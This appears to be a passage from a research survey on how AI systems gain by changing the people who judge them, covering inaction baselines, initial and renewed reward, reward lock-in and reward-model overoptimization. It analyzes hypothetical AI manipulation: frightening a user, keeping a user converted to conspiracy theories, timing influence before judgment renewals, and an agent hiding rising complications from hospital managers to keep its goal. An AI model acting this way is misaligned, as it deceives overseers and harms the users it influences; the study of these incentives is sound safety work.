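$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

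A policy is acceptable only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t$$

The AI thus has a total budget for influence, $B$, and a cap, $\delta_{\max}$. If preferences lie on a numerical scale, an AI that moves someone three points from the baseline and keeps them there for ten steps uses 30 points of its budget. A lasting shift eventually exhausts any fixed budget, even if the person welcomes the change.

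The formulas have two weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they can be from the baseline at any one time, so an AI could move someone to the cap in a single step. The measure also compares only averages. If an AI had an even chance of pushing someone five points to the left or five points to the right, the average would not move and the measured influence would be zero. Carroll and colleagues' constraint would detect this because it compares the whole range of possible outcomes. Kanwal and Tran present their constraint as a starting point and leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline open.

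### Which life without the AI?

All these designs need a baseline, and "without the AI" can mean several things for, say, a woman who has spent five years using an AI assistant to plan her work, follow the news and talk through decisions.

| Baseline | Whose judgment it gives | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant goes silent today | The woman as she is now, adjusting to its absence | Keeps the effects of the past five years and adds those of losing the assistant |
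| She never had an assistant | A woman who has lived five different years | May want things the real woman no longer cares about or has never heard of |
| She uses a competitor's assistant | The woman as another company's product would have shaped her | Hides any influence the two products share |

The inaction policy resembles the first row. The envelope example, in which nobody turns the AI on, is closer to the second if the AI has been in use for years. Someone who has just started using an AI gives much the same judgment under both, as in the simple examples, but a long-time user's two judgments can differ greatly.

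The baseline's starting date also matters. Farquhar and colleagues restart it from the person's current state at each new decision, so past influence becomes part of the starting point. Suppose an assistant shifts its user's views by two points a month as a side effect. A baseline that restarts every month never differs from her actual views by more than two points, though after a year she has moved 24. A baseline that began a year ago would show the whole shift, but it would require estimating how her views would have developed over a year without the assistant, which nobody has observed.

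If assistants from two competing companies both make people more dependent on AI advice, removing either one changes little, because people would switch to the other. Each therefore looks harmless when compared with a world that still has the other. Comparing people with a world that has neither would show the joint effect, but not how much of that effect is due to each company.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that inaction is hard to define in practice. They argue that the concept still helps in analyzing what an AI has an incentive to do, and that designers should be especially wary of influence where nobody can say what inaction would mean. This is a reasonable defense of using the baseline for analysis, but it helps less if a developer has to put a number on the baseline and train against it.

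### Estimating someone who doesn't exist

Even a well-defined baseline is hard to estimate. Farquhar and colleagues note that for effects lasting more than one step, experiments alone cannot identify a path-specific objective. The calculation requires the rest of the world to respond to the AI's actual action where the world affects the reward, but to the default action where the world affects the person. No experiment can produce both responses at once, so designers need either a simulator, which can, or further assumptions about cause and effect. Everitt and colleagues are more hopeful about estimating the counterfactual reward function. They argue that if people update reward functions through stable processes that work the same way in the actual and counterfactual histories, an agent can learn those processes from what it observes.

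Even a rough estimate of who the user would have been without the AI can remove the AI's incentive to change the user, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the AI does. But if the estimate is wrong, the AI may end up serving the judgments of someone the user would never have been, even though it has no reason to manipulate the user.

The recommender experiment gives an idea of how large such errors can be. When Carroll and colleagues trained an unpenalized recommender on their learned model of users, the model estimated the recommender's score by natural preferences at 1.48, but the true score was −1.83. For the penalized recommender, the estimate was 4.41 and the true score was 4.43. The model still ranked the penalized recommender well above the other, so it was accurate enough for choosing between them. But it made the manipulative recommender look harmless by this measure, even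 though the users were simulated and the designers had given the model the rule their choices followed.

Experiments can help estimate a technology's effect on groups. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election consumed less news, were less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. Such a study measures the effect of quitting a product, not what people would have been like if they had never used it. It also gives averages, while scoring an assistant that adapts to one user requires an estimate for that user.

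### When people drift somewhere bad

The Facebook study also shows that we still have to judge whether a baseline is good. Life without the platform included both lower polarization, which many people would call an improvement, and less news, which many would call a loss. A person's views without an AI also reflect advertising, peer pressure and chance. Bob's baseline includes the friend who talks him into conspiracy theories, and Diana's includes spending the evening on the couch.

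The stand-ins for inaction also influence people. In the 2022 experiment, random recommendations shifted users' preferences in roughly the opposite direction from the unpenalized recommenders. Penalizing a recommender for departing from the random baseline therefore pulls users toward the preferences a random feed would have given them.

Carroll and colleagues treat natural shifts as one kind of change that is probably safe, without claiming that they are good. They reason that if the shifts a recommender causes stay close to natural ones, "things shouldn't go too bad". A large departure is grounds for a closer look. They accept that this will penalize some harmless or helpful recommenders, and they combine several measures so that no single baseline decides everything. Their strongest argument is that ordinary engagement training doesn't penalize changing people, and zero is unlikely to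 be the right penalty. This supports using the baseline as a warning sign or for a modest penalty, but not a strict rule that people must end up as they would have been without the recommender.

Kanwal and Tran reject inaction as a general standard. They argue that it suits cases where the danger is manipulation, but not those where a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, because an AI may have to intervene there to protect the person's agency. For education, they suggest comparing an AI with a human tutor. A student's growing interest in mathematics would then count as excessive influence only if it went well beyond what a tutor would have inspired. This allows for teaching, but the baseline now describes the influence someone considers appropriate, rather than who the student would have been without help. Parents who disagree about what a good tutor does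 will therefore disagree about the baseline.

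## If the judgment is fixed, does the AI still gain by changing the person?

An AI can gain from changing someone's preferences in two ways. The person may then judge the AI's work more favorably, and they may also behave differently, which alters the outcomes being judged. Scoring by the person's initial preferences, or by the preferences they would have had without the AI, removes the first gain but not the second, because the person still acts on their changed preferences.

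### The route through behavior

Carroll and colleagues describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, and he then drinks two.

| What the AI does | Units he aims for | Units he drinks | Day's score by his original preferences | Day's score by his preferences that day |
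|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Frightens him | 3 | 2 | 0 | −5 |

An AI that scores every day by his original preferences gains a point a day by frightening him. He loses four points a day by his own reckoning, since he now worries about his health and still misses his target. His new verdict is worse than the old one, and the AI ignores both the verdict and the worry. It gains because the new target changes what he does:

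$$\text{AI's action} \rightarrow \text{new preferences} \rightarrow \text{behavior} \rightarrow \text{outcome} \rightarrow \text{score by old preferences}$$

Scoring the AI by the preferences he would have had without it leads to the same plan, because he would have kept aiming for two.

Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is implausible. It also gives the AI no gentler option, such as leaving a glass of water on the man's desk. If both methods worked equally well, this score would favor neither. A reward function can depend on the AI's actions as well as their results, so the man's original preferences could include a penalty for frightening him. But he would need to have judged in advance every method the AI might find.

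Approval-based designs handle this better in one respect. The supervisor rates the AI's proposal to frighten him, so he can object to the method, and the AI gets no credit later if he drinks the water.

### An arrow missing from the diagram

Everitt and colleagues showed that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function, but they assumed that the function is "private", meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A function stored in a computer may satisfy this assumption, but a person's preferences don't, because the person acts on them too.

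Let $\theta_2$ be the person's preferences after the AI's first action, and let $B_2$ be what the person does next. The AI can then gain along this path, even if it scores the outcome by the person's original preferences:

$$A_1 \rightarrow \theta_2 \rightarrow B_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R_3$$

This path resembles the one that gives a TI-considering agent a reason to guard its reward function, but it runs through the person's behavior instead of the agent's next decision. A TI-ignoring agent lacks that reason because it mispredicts its own future decisions. To lack a reason to change the person, it would also have to mispredict the person's behavior, and expect a man it has frightened to keep drinking one unit a day.

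Farquhar and colleagues introduce this error on purpose in their path-specific objectives. Their general diagram includes an arrow from the delicate part of the world, such as a person's views, to everything else, and they note that work on reward tampering often omits this arrow. Their simulation uses the person's default views both to score outcomes and to predict behavior. In such a simulation, the frightened man still drinks one unit, so the AI gains nothing by frightening him.

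Designers can therefore close the second route, but only by replacing both the person who judges the AI and the person whose behavior it predicts. This makes the AI's plans less accurate. If designers treated a pupil's interests as delicate, an AI tutor would predict no benefit from making the pupil curious, because the simulated pupil would study no harder afterwards.

### Bob is pushed back, and Derek becomes a poet

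In other examples from Carroll and colleagues, fixed preferences lead to unwelcome influence by a different route. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts interacting with him, and the AI scores every step by the preferences he has then. Showing him a conspiracy theory earns 100 points, and doing nothing loses 100.

Now suppose there is a small chance at each step that Bob recovers on his own. The scores don't change when he recovers, so the AI shows him another conspiracy theory and turns him back. If he recovered before each of ten steps, the AI would turn him back ten times and give itself 1,000 points. By the preferences Bob held at the start of each step, the total would be −1,000.

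Reward lock-in occurs when an AI keeps a person's preferences the same as those used to score it, or restores those preferences if they have changed. Carroll and colleagues adapted the term from "value lock-in", which other writers use for the danger that advanced AI might freeze the values of a whole society. They apply the idea to one person interacting with one AI system.

Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences can also lead it to move the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man they call Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores it at −10 per step. An AI scored by his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him to remain one. After 20 steps as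 a poet, his own scores total −200. Carroll and colleagues point out that nothing limits how unhappy such a person could become, because his unhappiness never enters the AI's score.

In both models, the AI earns points for showing Bob conspiracy theories and for Derek's life as a poet, regardless of how either man changes as a result. The models also leave out anything the two men might do in response. A real Bob who had recovered could close the app, and a real Derek could stop writing. The AI would then have a further reason to prevent Bob's recovery or dull Derek's dislike, because either man could lower its score by acting on his new preferences.

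### A robot that guards someone's taste for plates

In the kitchen example, the AI does gain through the person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a person and a robot make soup together. A soup takes three onions and one plate, and it earns 25 points. The person also cares which job they do:

$$R_\theta = \text{game points} + \theta \cdot (\text{onions the person delivers}) + (1-\theta) \cdot (\text{plates the person delivers})$$

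Doing a job makes the person like it more. Each onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. Kanwal and Tran cite some evidence for this kind of change, from research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

The person starts with $\theta = 0$, so they enjoy only delivering plates. By those preferences, a soup is worth 26 points if the person delivers the plate and 25 if they supply the onions while the robot delivers the plate. Later, the person wanders into a corner of the kitchen and notices they could drop an onion into a pot on the way back.

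This onion loses no points under the person's initial preferences, and it helps the team finish a soup. But it would raise $\theta$ to ½, and the person would then prefer to work with onions. The robot would lose a point on every later soup, so the robot blocks the person's way. If the person had grown to like onions completely, they would have rated each soup 28.

A robot that maximized real-time reward would push the person in the opposite direction, blocking the plates until they gave up and started on the onions. Both robots use the same tactic, and neither lets the person find out what they like by trying both jobs.

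The initial-reward robot doesn't gain much. If blocking the person lost the team one soup, the robot would need 26 more soups to make up for it, assuming the team worked equally fast either way. Carroll and colleagues present the case as a thought experiment, so it shows that the incentive can exist, but not that a trained robot would find it.

### Serving a fixed preference through false beliefs

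The man who drinks too little could object that his preferences never changed. He always wanted to be healthy, and the AI exaggerated the danger. On this account, the AI served a fixed preference by giving him a false belief.

An AI can gain from false beliefs whether its score depends on what people think happened or on what really happened. Suppose a user always gives 1 point for having a ticket and 0 for not having one. If the score depends on the user's report, the AI can earn the point by telling the user that a failed booking went through. If the score depends on whether the ticket exists, that lie earns it nothing. But false beliefs can still raise its score when they change what people do, as they did with the water.

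Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring each outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct. This deals with the lie about the ticket if someone can find out what happened without relying on the AI. It doesn't help with the man and the water, because his original preferences give two units the higher score even when he knows all the facts.

An AI can also protect its goal by giving people false beliefs. Suppose a hospital's managers tell an AI to schedule operations so that waiting times fall, and would change that goal if they learned that complications were rising. A TI-considering agent can gain by hiding the complications, because a new goal would change its later decisions. The agent scores every plan with its current reward function, so the judgment is fixed, but it still has a reason to mislead the people who could replace that function. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't have that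 reason, though it could still gain by hiding the complications if worried managers would cancel operations themselves.

Even an AI that fully shares a person's goals may have reason to limit what that person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a person and an AI assistant with the same unchanging reward function, which only the person knows at first. Neither can see everything that happens. The paper defines the assistant as interfering with the person's observations if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person more information.

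"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" proves that the best assistant sometimes interferes with what the person sees, even when the person plays perfectly. If the assistant knows something it can't communicate any other way, its choice of what to hide can serve as a signal. However, there is always an equally good arrangement in which the assistant's policy as a whole hides nothing. An assistant may also withhold information to learn what the person wants from what they choose without it. It no longer has this reason to withhold information if the person can tell it what they want.

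The assistant also has a reason to interfere because people make mistakes. The Boltzmann model, a standard way to represent this, assumes that people choose each option with probability proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its expected value. Suppose one option is always worth 5, while another is worth 4.5 or −4.5 with equal probability. If the assistant reveals that the second option is worth 4.5, the person picks it by mistake 38% of the time. If the assistant reveals nothing, the person treats the second option as worth 0 on average and picks it less than 1% of the time. Keeping quiet raises the person's average reward from 4.91 to 4.97.

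Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though they are less certain than they could have been. Users of real AI systems rarely know the policy, so the same behavior could easily mislead them. The person's preferences are fixed and the assistant shares them, so choosing a different judge would not remove these reasons to interfere. In an experimental model, Emmons and colleagues found that assistants had a stronger incentive to interfere when they had more private information, though interfering also destroyed information the person could have used.

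### What counts as an incentive

Researchers disagree about whether a fixed judge removes the incentive to influence people partly because they define an incentive differently. In the wide sense that Carroll and colleagues use, a policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes how likely they are to pass through any sequence of cognitive states, $\xi^\theta$, compared with the inaction policy:

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

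Any difference counts as influence, however small or welcome. But the AI has an incentive to influence the person only if every optimal policy does so. If even one doesn't, there is no incentive, although the AI might still follow one that does.

The narrower idea is the instrumental control incentive, which Everitt and colleagues define in their work on agent incentives. In the case of the recommender, imagine that it shows its usual post, but to a user whose opinions are as some other post would have left them. If the expected number of clicks would be different, the recommender stands to gain or lose through the user's opinions. In general, an AI has an instrumental control incentive over something, $X$, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is some action $a$ for which

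$$\mathbb{E}[\,U_{X(a)} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid o\,]$$

Here $U$ is the AI's total score when it follows $\pi^*$, $o$ is the information it has when it decides, and $U_{X(a)}$ is the score it would get if $X$ alone had the value that action $a$ would give it. This definition leaves out side effects because it requires that changing $X$ alone would change the score.

The two definitions give different answers for some of the examples. In each row below, the person's initial preferences are the judge.

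| Case | Does the AI's best plan change how the person develops? | Does the AI gain through that change? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob starts out natural | No | No |
| Bob starts out influenced | Yes, it prevents his recovery | No, it gains by showing him the theories |
| Derek | Yes, he comes to dislike being a poet | No, it gains from his being one |
| The man who drinks too little | Yes, he aims higher | Yes, he drinks more because he aims higher |
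| The kitchen | Yes, the person never learns to like onions | Yes, the person goes on delivering plates |

For Derek and for the Bob who starts out influenced, the AI no longer has an incentive in the narrow sense, but it still has one in the wide sense. In the last two rows, it has an incentive in both senses. Carroll and colleagues write that initial reward removes "direct" incentives for influence. That is correct if "direct" refers only to the gain from a changed verdict, but their kitchen example contradicts it if "direct" covers every gain that passes through the person's preferences.

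### Why removing the direct gain may still be worthwhile

Farquhar and colleagues offer the best defense of these designs, using a distinction from computer security. A system is safe if it withstands ordinary use and secure if it withstands deliberate attack. Making people type "Delete my_repo" before deleting a project prevents accidents, but it won't stop an intruder. A secret password would help against both. Farquhar and colleagues think their approach works best for things that are safe but not secure, and they give users' preferences as a typical example. An AI that gains by changing people is like the intruder, because training rewards it for finding their weak points, while an AI that changes people only as a side effect is more like an ordinary user.

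Under real-time reward, an AI can raise its score by making someone as easy to please as possible. Initial reward prevents this because the AI is scored by the person's original standards. It gains from influencing someone only if the influence brings about something the original person wanted, such as more water or a life of poetry, though it may do so in a way that person would hate.

Carroll and colleagues answer that side effects may be harmful. They use the wider definition because many real settings do not seem stable enough to rely on the narrow one. They also point to Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, which kept changing its users after it stopped gaining from the changes. Farquhar and colleagues cite a warning by Armstrong and Gorman that an AI may systematically influence something it has no incentive to influence, if that thing is statistically related to its score.

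Influenced Bob illustrates the warning. The AI gains nothing from his beliefs, but it pushes him back every time he recovers, as reliably as it would if it did gain from them. The security comparison is persuasive where side effects are small or have no consistent direction, but it fails where the behavior that earns the score also changes the person.

A cap on influence like the one Kanwal and Tran propose could work alongside a fixed judge. For the man who drinks too little, the cap would limit how far the AI may move his target. A tight enough cap would stop the AI from frightening him, even though his original preferences favor the result.

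## What happens when the judgment goes out of date, and can it be renewed?

An AI that scores its work by an earlier judgment may keep using that judgment long after the person gave it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard the ban and order her fast food. An assistant that scores its actions by her original judgment refuses.

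Whether it should refuse depends on what happened in between. Her judgment could have gone out of date in three ways, each with its own remedy:

| What went out of date | How it might happen to Alice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Her information | A test shows that her illness has nothing to do with her diet | Let her judge again with the new facts |
| Her circumstances | She has recovered | Ask her again and give recent answers more weight |
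| The AI's model of her judgment | The model learned from her ratings of burgers and fries, and wrongly rejects a bean burger | Collect her ratings of the new cases |

Alice might also simply care less about her health than she used to, which is a change of value, not of fact.

Carroll and colleagues describe a more troubling case. Developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with her fast food, though she might have been horrified before the assistant influenced her. Every remedy in the table consults Alice again, so each may rely on judgments the assistant has already changed.

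### Judging after the consequences

People who rate advice as soon as they hear it have to guess how it will turn out, and the AI can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose that evaluators see the consequences before they give a rating. They simulate the consequences, because exposing people to real ones would be costly and sometimes unethical. In their main test, a chatbot advises a customer who can't see the features of the products on sale:

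1. The customer asks the chatbot about the products.
2. The customer buys one of three products or none.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the customer's needs.
4. The evaluator rates the chatbot, knowing both the conversation and the outcome.

The chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by lying about it. Let $\theta$ be the customer's preferences, $z$ their state of mind after the conversation, and $EU(s, z; \theta)$ the value they can expect if the true state of the world is $s$. The two kinds of rating then estimate different quantities:

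$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z; \theta)\big]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s, z; \theta)\big]$$

In the first, $s$ comes from the customer's beliefs, $b$, which the chatbot's words can change. In the second, it comes from the simulator's beliefs, $P^W$. Developers can keep the chatbot's words from affecting the simulator's beliefs by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. A false claim that a television has 8K resolution may still persuade the customer to buy it, but the simulated television won't have 8K. The simulator can be wrong about the world without giving the chatbot a reason to lie, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer.

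Liang and colleagues used a language model to play the customer and the evaluator during training. They scored the true value of each decision as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. When the evaluator rated the chatbot immediately, satisfaction rose during training while true value fell below zero. When the evaluator saw the outcome before rating, both rose.

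Two hundred people then used chatbots trained in the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
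| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

This is strong evidence that hindsight helps when a rater lacks facts. It is weak evidence about raters whose preferences the AI has changed, because Liang and colleagues assigned each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution, that stayed the same throughout. Their formulas also use the same $\theta$ before and after the conversation. The evaluator still sees the conversation, so flattery could improve the rating. Participants who bought nothing also learned nothing new, so they could not discover that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The booking chatbot that Williams and Carroll trained learned to do something similar.

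Scoring by hindsight is the opposite of scoring by an earlier judgment, because it uses what the person thinks later. If Bob had been converted to the conspiracy theories, he would still approve of them after seeing their consequences.

One way to tell whether a later judge is better informed or merely more influenced is to give the new information to someone the AI hasn't influenced. A shopper who never spoke to the chatbot would rate the television lower after learning that it lacks 8K. But natural Bob still gives conspiracy theories −100 if he learns that he would come to enjoy them. The original Alice would probably lift her ban if a doctor told her that her diet didn't matter, but not because an assistant had found a way to stop her worrying. Where this test is possible, designers can combine the two remedies by applying the earlier preferences to later facts, but they need a source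 for those facts other than the AI.

### Changed circumstances and changeable answers

New facts don't help much if the person's situation has changed and their old preferences no longer suit it. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) addresses preferences that drift because of outside events, such as changes in society. Its training method gives older ratings exponentially less weight. If each round counted 0.9 times as much as the next, a rating ten rounds old would have about 35% of the weight of a new one. In tests with simulated drift, the method outperformed methods that ignored the age of the data, and it did no worse when preferences stayed the same.

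*PEARL* (2026) describes an experiment in which 75% of simulated users gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds and then kept the new ones. Rewards fell sharply for every method during the change, but a method that kept relying on its outdated predictions recovered more slowly than those that continued to explore.

In both cases, the researchers themselves changed the preferences. If an AI had changed them instead, giving recent ratings more weight would reward the AI sooner for the change, because the weights depend only on when a rating was given, not on why it differs from earlier ones.

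People may also give a different answer without any lasting change in their judgment. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed responses from 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, and participants changed their answers to these about 6–20% of the time on average. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

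Some participants seemed to simplify how they decided, for instance by considering fewer features of the patients. Others' answers varied in a way that looked random, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore random ones, but that people's choices alone are often not enough to tell the two apart. Renewing a judgment from a single new answer therefore risks replacing a considered view with a momentary one. Asking the same question several times would help with random variation but not with lasting influence, because an influenced person may answer consistently.

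### When the model of a judgment stops working

A stored judgment can fail even if the person hasn't changed. For example, a reward model learns from ratings of the answers an AI gave before training. Training then changes the AI's answers, so the reward model has to score kinds of answers that nobody rated. The AI can find answers that the reward model scores highly but the person would not.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using a large, fixed reward model in place of a human judge, because human ratings were too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

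They measured how far the AI had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence). In the simpler of their two methods, the AI writes many answers and the copy picks the best. The original judge's score then follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the copy. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.1, optimization would help until $d$ reached 5 and would have undone all its benefit by 10. Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also rises and then falls.

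Larger copies and more ratings improved the results, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. A developer therefore can't use their formulas to calculate how much more training a given number of new ratings would make safe.

The obvious remedy is to collect ratings of the AI's new answers and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds, again with a large, fixed reward model as the judge. After one round, the AI's true score fell below zero when training moved it far enough from its starting point, but after four rounds the score was still positive at the same distance. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

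The best results in this experiment came from pooling the ratings from every round. Son and colleagues advise discounting old ratings, but the judge here never changed, so its earlier ones were still correct. A developer who wants to renew a judgment therefore needs to know whether the person or only the model has gone out of date before deciding what to do with old data.

Restarting the AI from its original version in each round also helped. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version instead, an AI that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover even when trained with a new one.

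The new ratings also have to come from outside the system. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes image generators trained on the scores of their own built-in judge. With the judge frozen, its agreement with an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A separate experiment updated the judge between rounds using its own labels for the latest images. Agreement recovered to 0.50 after the first update but only to 0.19 after the fourth, and it declined again within every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise concludes that human ratings remain necessary for language models. It also warns that an AI and a judge that change together may settle into cheating that is harder to detect.

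How often a judgment needs renewing depends on how quickly the AI changes. According to *CoRe* (2026), a video generator can move outside the range where its reward model is reliable within a few hundred training updates, too quickly for separate rounds of retraining to keep up. *CoRe* therefore retrains the reward model continually on the generator's current output. That is practical for a model that judges videos, but nobody can question a person about their preferences every few hundred updates.

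### Does renewal restore the incentive?

Renewing a judgment keeps it current by letting it depend on what the person is like later. If the AI can influence the person before the renewal, it may be able to shape the judgment that will be used to score it.

The following calculation uses Bob's scores to illustrate when this is worthwhile, and is not a result from Carroll and colleagues. Suppose someone records Bob's judgment every *n* steps and uses it to score the next *n*. Bob starts in his natural state, and the AI plans across the renewal, adding up the scores it expects under both the old and new judgments.

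While natural Bob's judgment is in force, each conspiracy theory scores −100 instead of the 10 for doing nothing, a loss of 110. Early in the period, the AI gets nothing in return. On the last step before the renewal, the same 110 points buy a new judge. Influenced Bob then gives the AI 100 points a step for showing him conspiracy theories, 90 more than it would have earned by leaving natural Bob alone. Over the next period, the net gain is

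$$90n - 110$$

| Steps between renewals | Gain over the next period | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 110 | −20 |
| 2 | 180 | 110 | 70 |
| 7 | 630 | 110 | 520 |
| 30 | 2,700 | 110 | 2,590 |

Influence is worthwhile from *n* = 2, when one step of influence is followed by two of reward. Those three steps match Carroll and colleagues' finding that influence becomes worthwhile from the third step when Bob scores each step as it happens.

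The less often the judgment is renewed, the more the AI gains by influencing each renewal. The influence also becomes harder to notice in advance, because with 30 steps between renewals, the AI leaves Bob alone for 29 of them. Renewing at every step removes the gain over a single period, but not if the AI looks further ahead, because it gets 180 points from two steps under the influenced judge and gives up the same 110. No interval is both long enough to keep the judgment independent and short enough that the AI gains nothing by influencing it.

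An AI that plans only with its current judge doesn't do this. Just before the renewal, it scores the whole future by natural Bob's judgment, so converting him loses 110 points and gains nothing. This is the agent from the reward-tampering work that ignores later changes to its goal. Carroll and colleagues work out how it would behave in their examples if it updated its judge and replanned at every step. It leaves natural Bob alone, but if something else converts him, it starts showing him conspiracy theories, which keeps him converted. It also encourages Derek to become a poet but stops once he dislikes the life, unlike an AI scored by his original ambition.

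Renewal can fail even when the AI has no incentive to influence the next judge. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodically retraining a reward model may not undo reward lock-in, because a locked-in person, like the Bob who starts out as a conspiracy theorist, may endorse their present state again.

### Selection can reward what planning ignores

Planning only with the present judge won't protect Bob unless the rest of the training process does the same. Developers often run several versions of a system and keep the ones that perform best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, show that this outer loop of selection can teach a myopic learner to pursue benefits beyond its planning horizon. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and revealed if training leads the learner to act on it.

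Their outer loop regularly replaced the worst learners with copies of the best, as in Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation. Here it replaced the worst fifth. They tested it in a small game where a learner either cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating takes half a point off the current reward and adds a full point to the next step's reward. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. A myopic learner should still defect, because it counts only the half point it would lose now by cooperating.

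Ordinary myopic learners almost always defected. With the outer loop and a large population, learners often cooperated, although each still trained only for its immediate reward. The outer loop kept the learners with the best scores, and those tended to be the ones whose earlier actions had made it easier to score well. The same thing happened in a prediction task, where one kind of bad guess made later predictions easier.

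Selecting after every step didn't prevent this. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it now receives the reward for that earlier cooperation. Even without an outer loop, a version of Q-learning with a horizon of one cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It attributed rewards produced by earlier cooperation to its current cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing people an article made them more interested in similar ones, and people who disliked their recommendations used the service less. The outer loop made recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. When recommenders with and without the outer loop were compared at equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly capable systems used their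 influence on users' interests.

The same could happen with a renewed judgment. Suppose a company runs several assistants through two renewal periods and keeps the one with the highest total score. All of them plan only with their present judge, but one happens to show Bob a conspiracy theory just before the renewal. If renewals are a week apart and the assistants take one step a day, that assistant finishes 520 points ahead, and the company copies it.

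Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner collects the benefits of its influence. This brought cooperation in the game close to its level without an outer loop, except in some runs with small populations and very frequent selection. It did not work well in the news simulation, which is much closer to the systems people use. A company would do better to compare its assistants using judgments people made before any of them were in use, though those would be the oldest judgments available.

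### When to ask again

A renewal rule has to specify when the person gives a new judgment. The simplest rule is a fixed date, but an AI can time its influence to match it. Unannounced dates make this harder. If a renewal is equally likely after any step and comes every *n* steps on average, the AI has to keep influencing Bob until one happens, and it loses an average of 110*n* by doing so. It gains only 90*n* over the next period. Unannounced dates therefore weaken the incentive to influence Bob, but they don't remove it, because an AI that plans over two further periods still gains more than it loses.

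Researchers have tested renewing judgments on a schedule, but for other problems. Wolf and colleagues showed that scheduled renewal improves a reward model when the judge never changes. Keswani and colleagues showed how much people's answers vary between sessions when no AI is trying to change them. Neither experiment gave an AI the chance to gain by influencing the next judge.

Renewal could instead wait for the person to ask. This respects people's authority over their own preferences and avoids bothering those who are satisfied. But Alice's order for fast food is such a request, and honoring it at once would defeat the purpose of her ban. A request can also be easier to exploit than a scheduled date. Once converted, Bob dislikes being left alone and would ask for a new judgment immediately, so the AI could influence him on any day. If Bob recovered while the AI was benefiting from an influenced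 judgment, the AI would gain by talking him out of asking for a new one.

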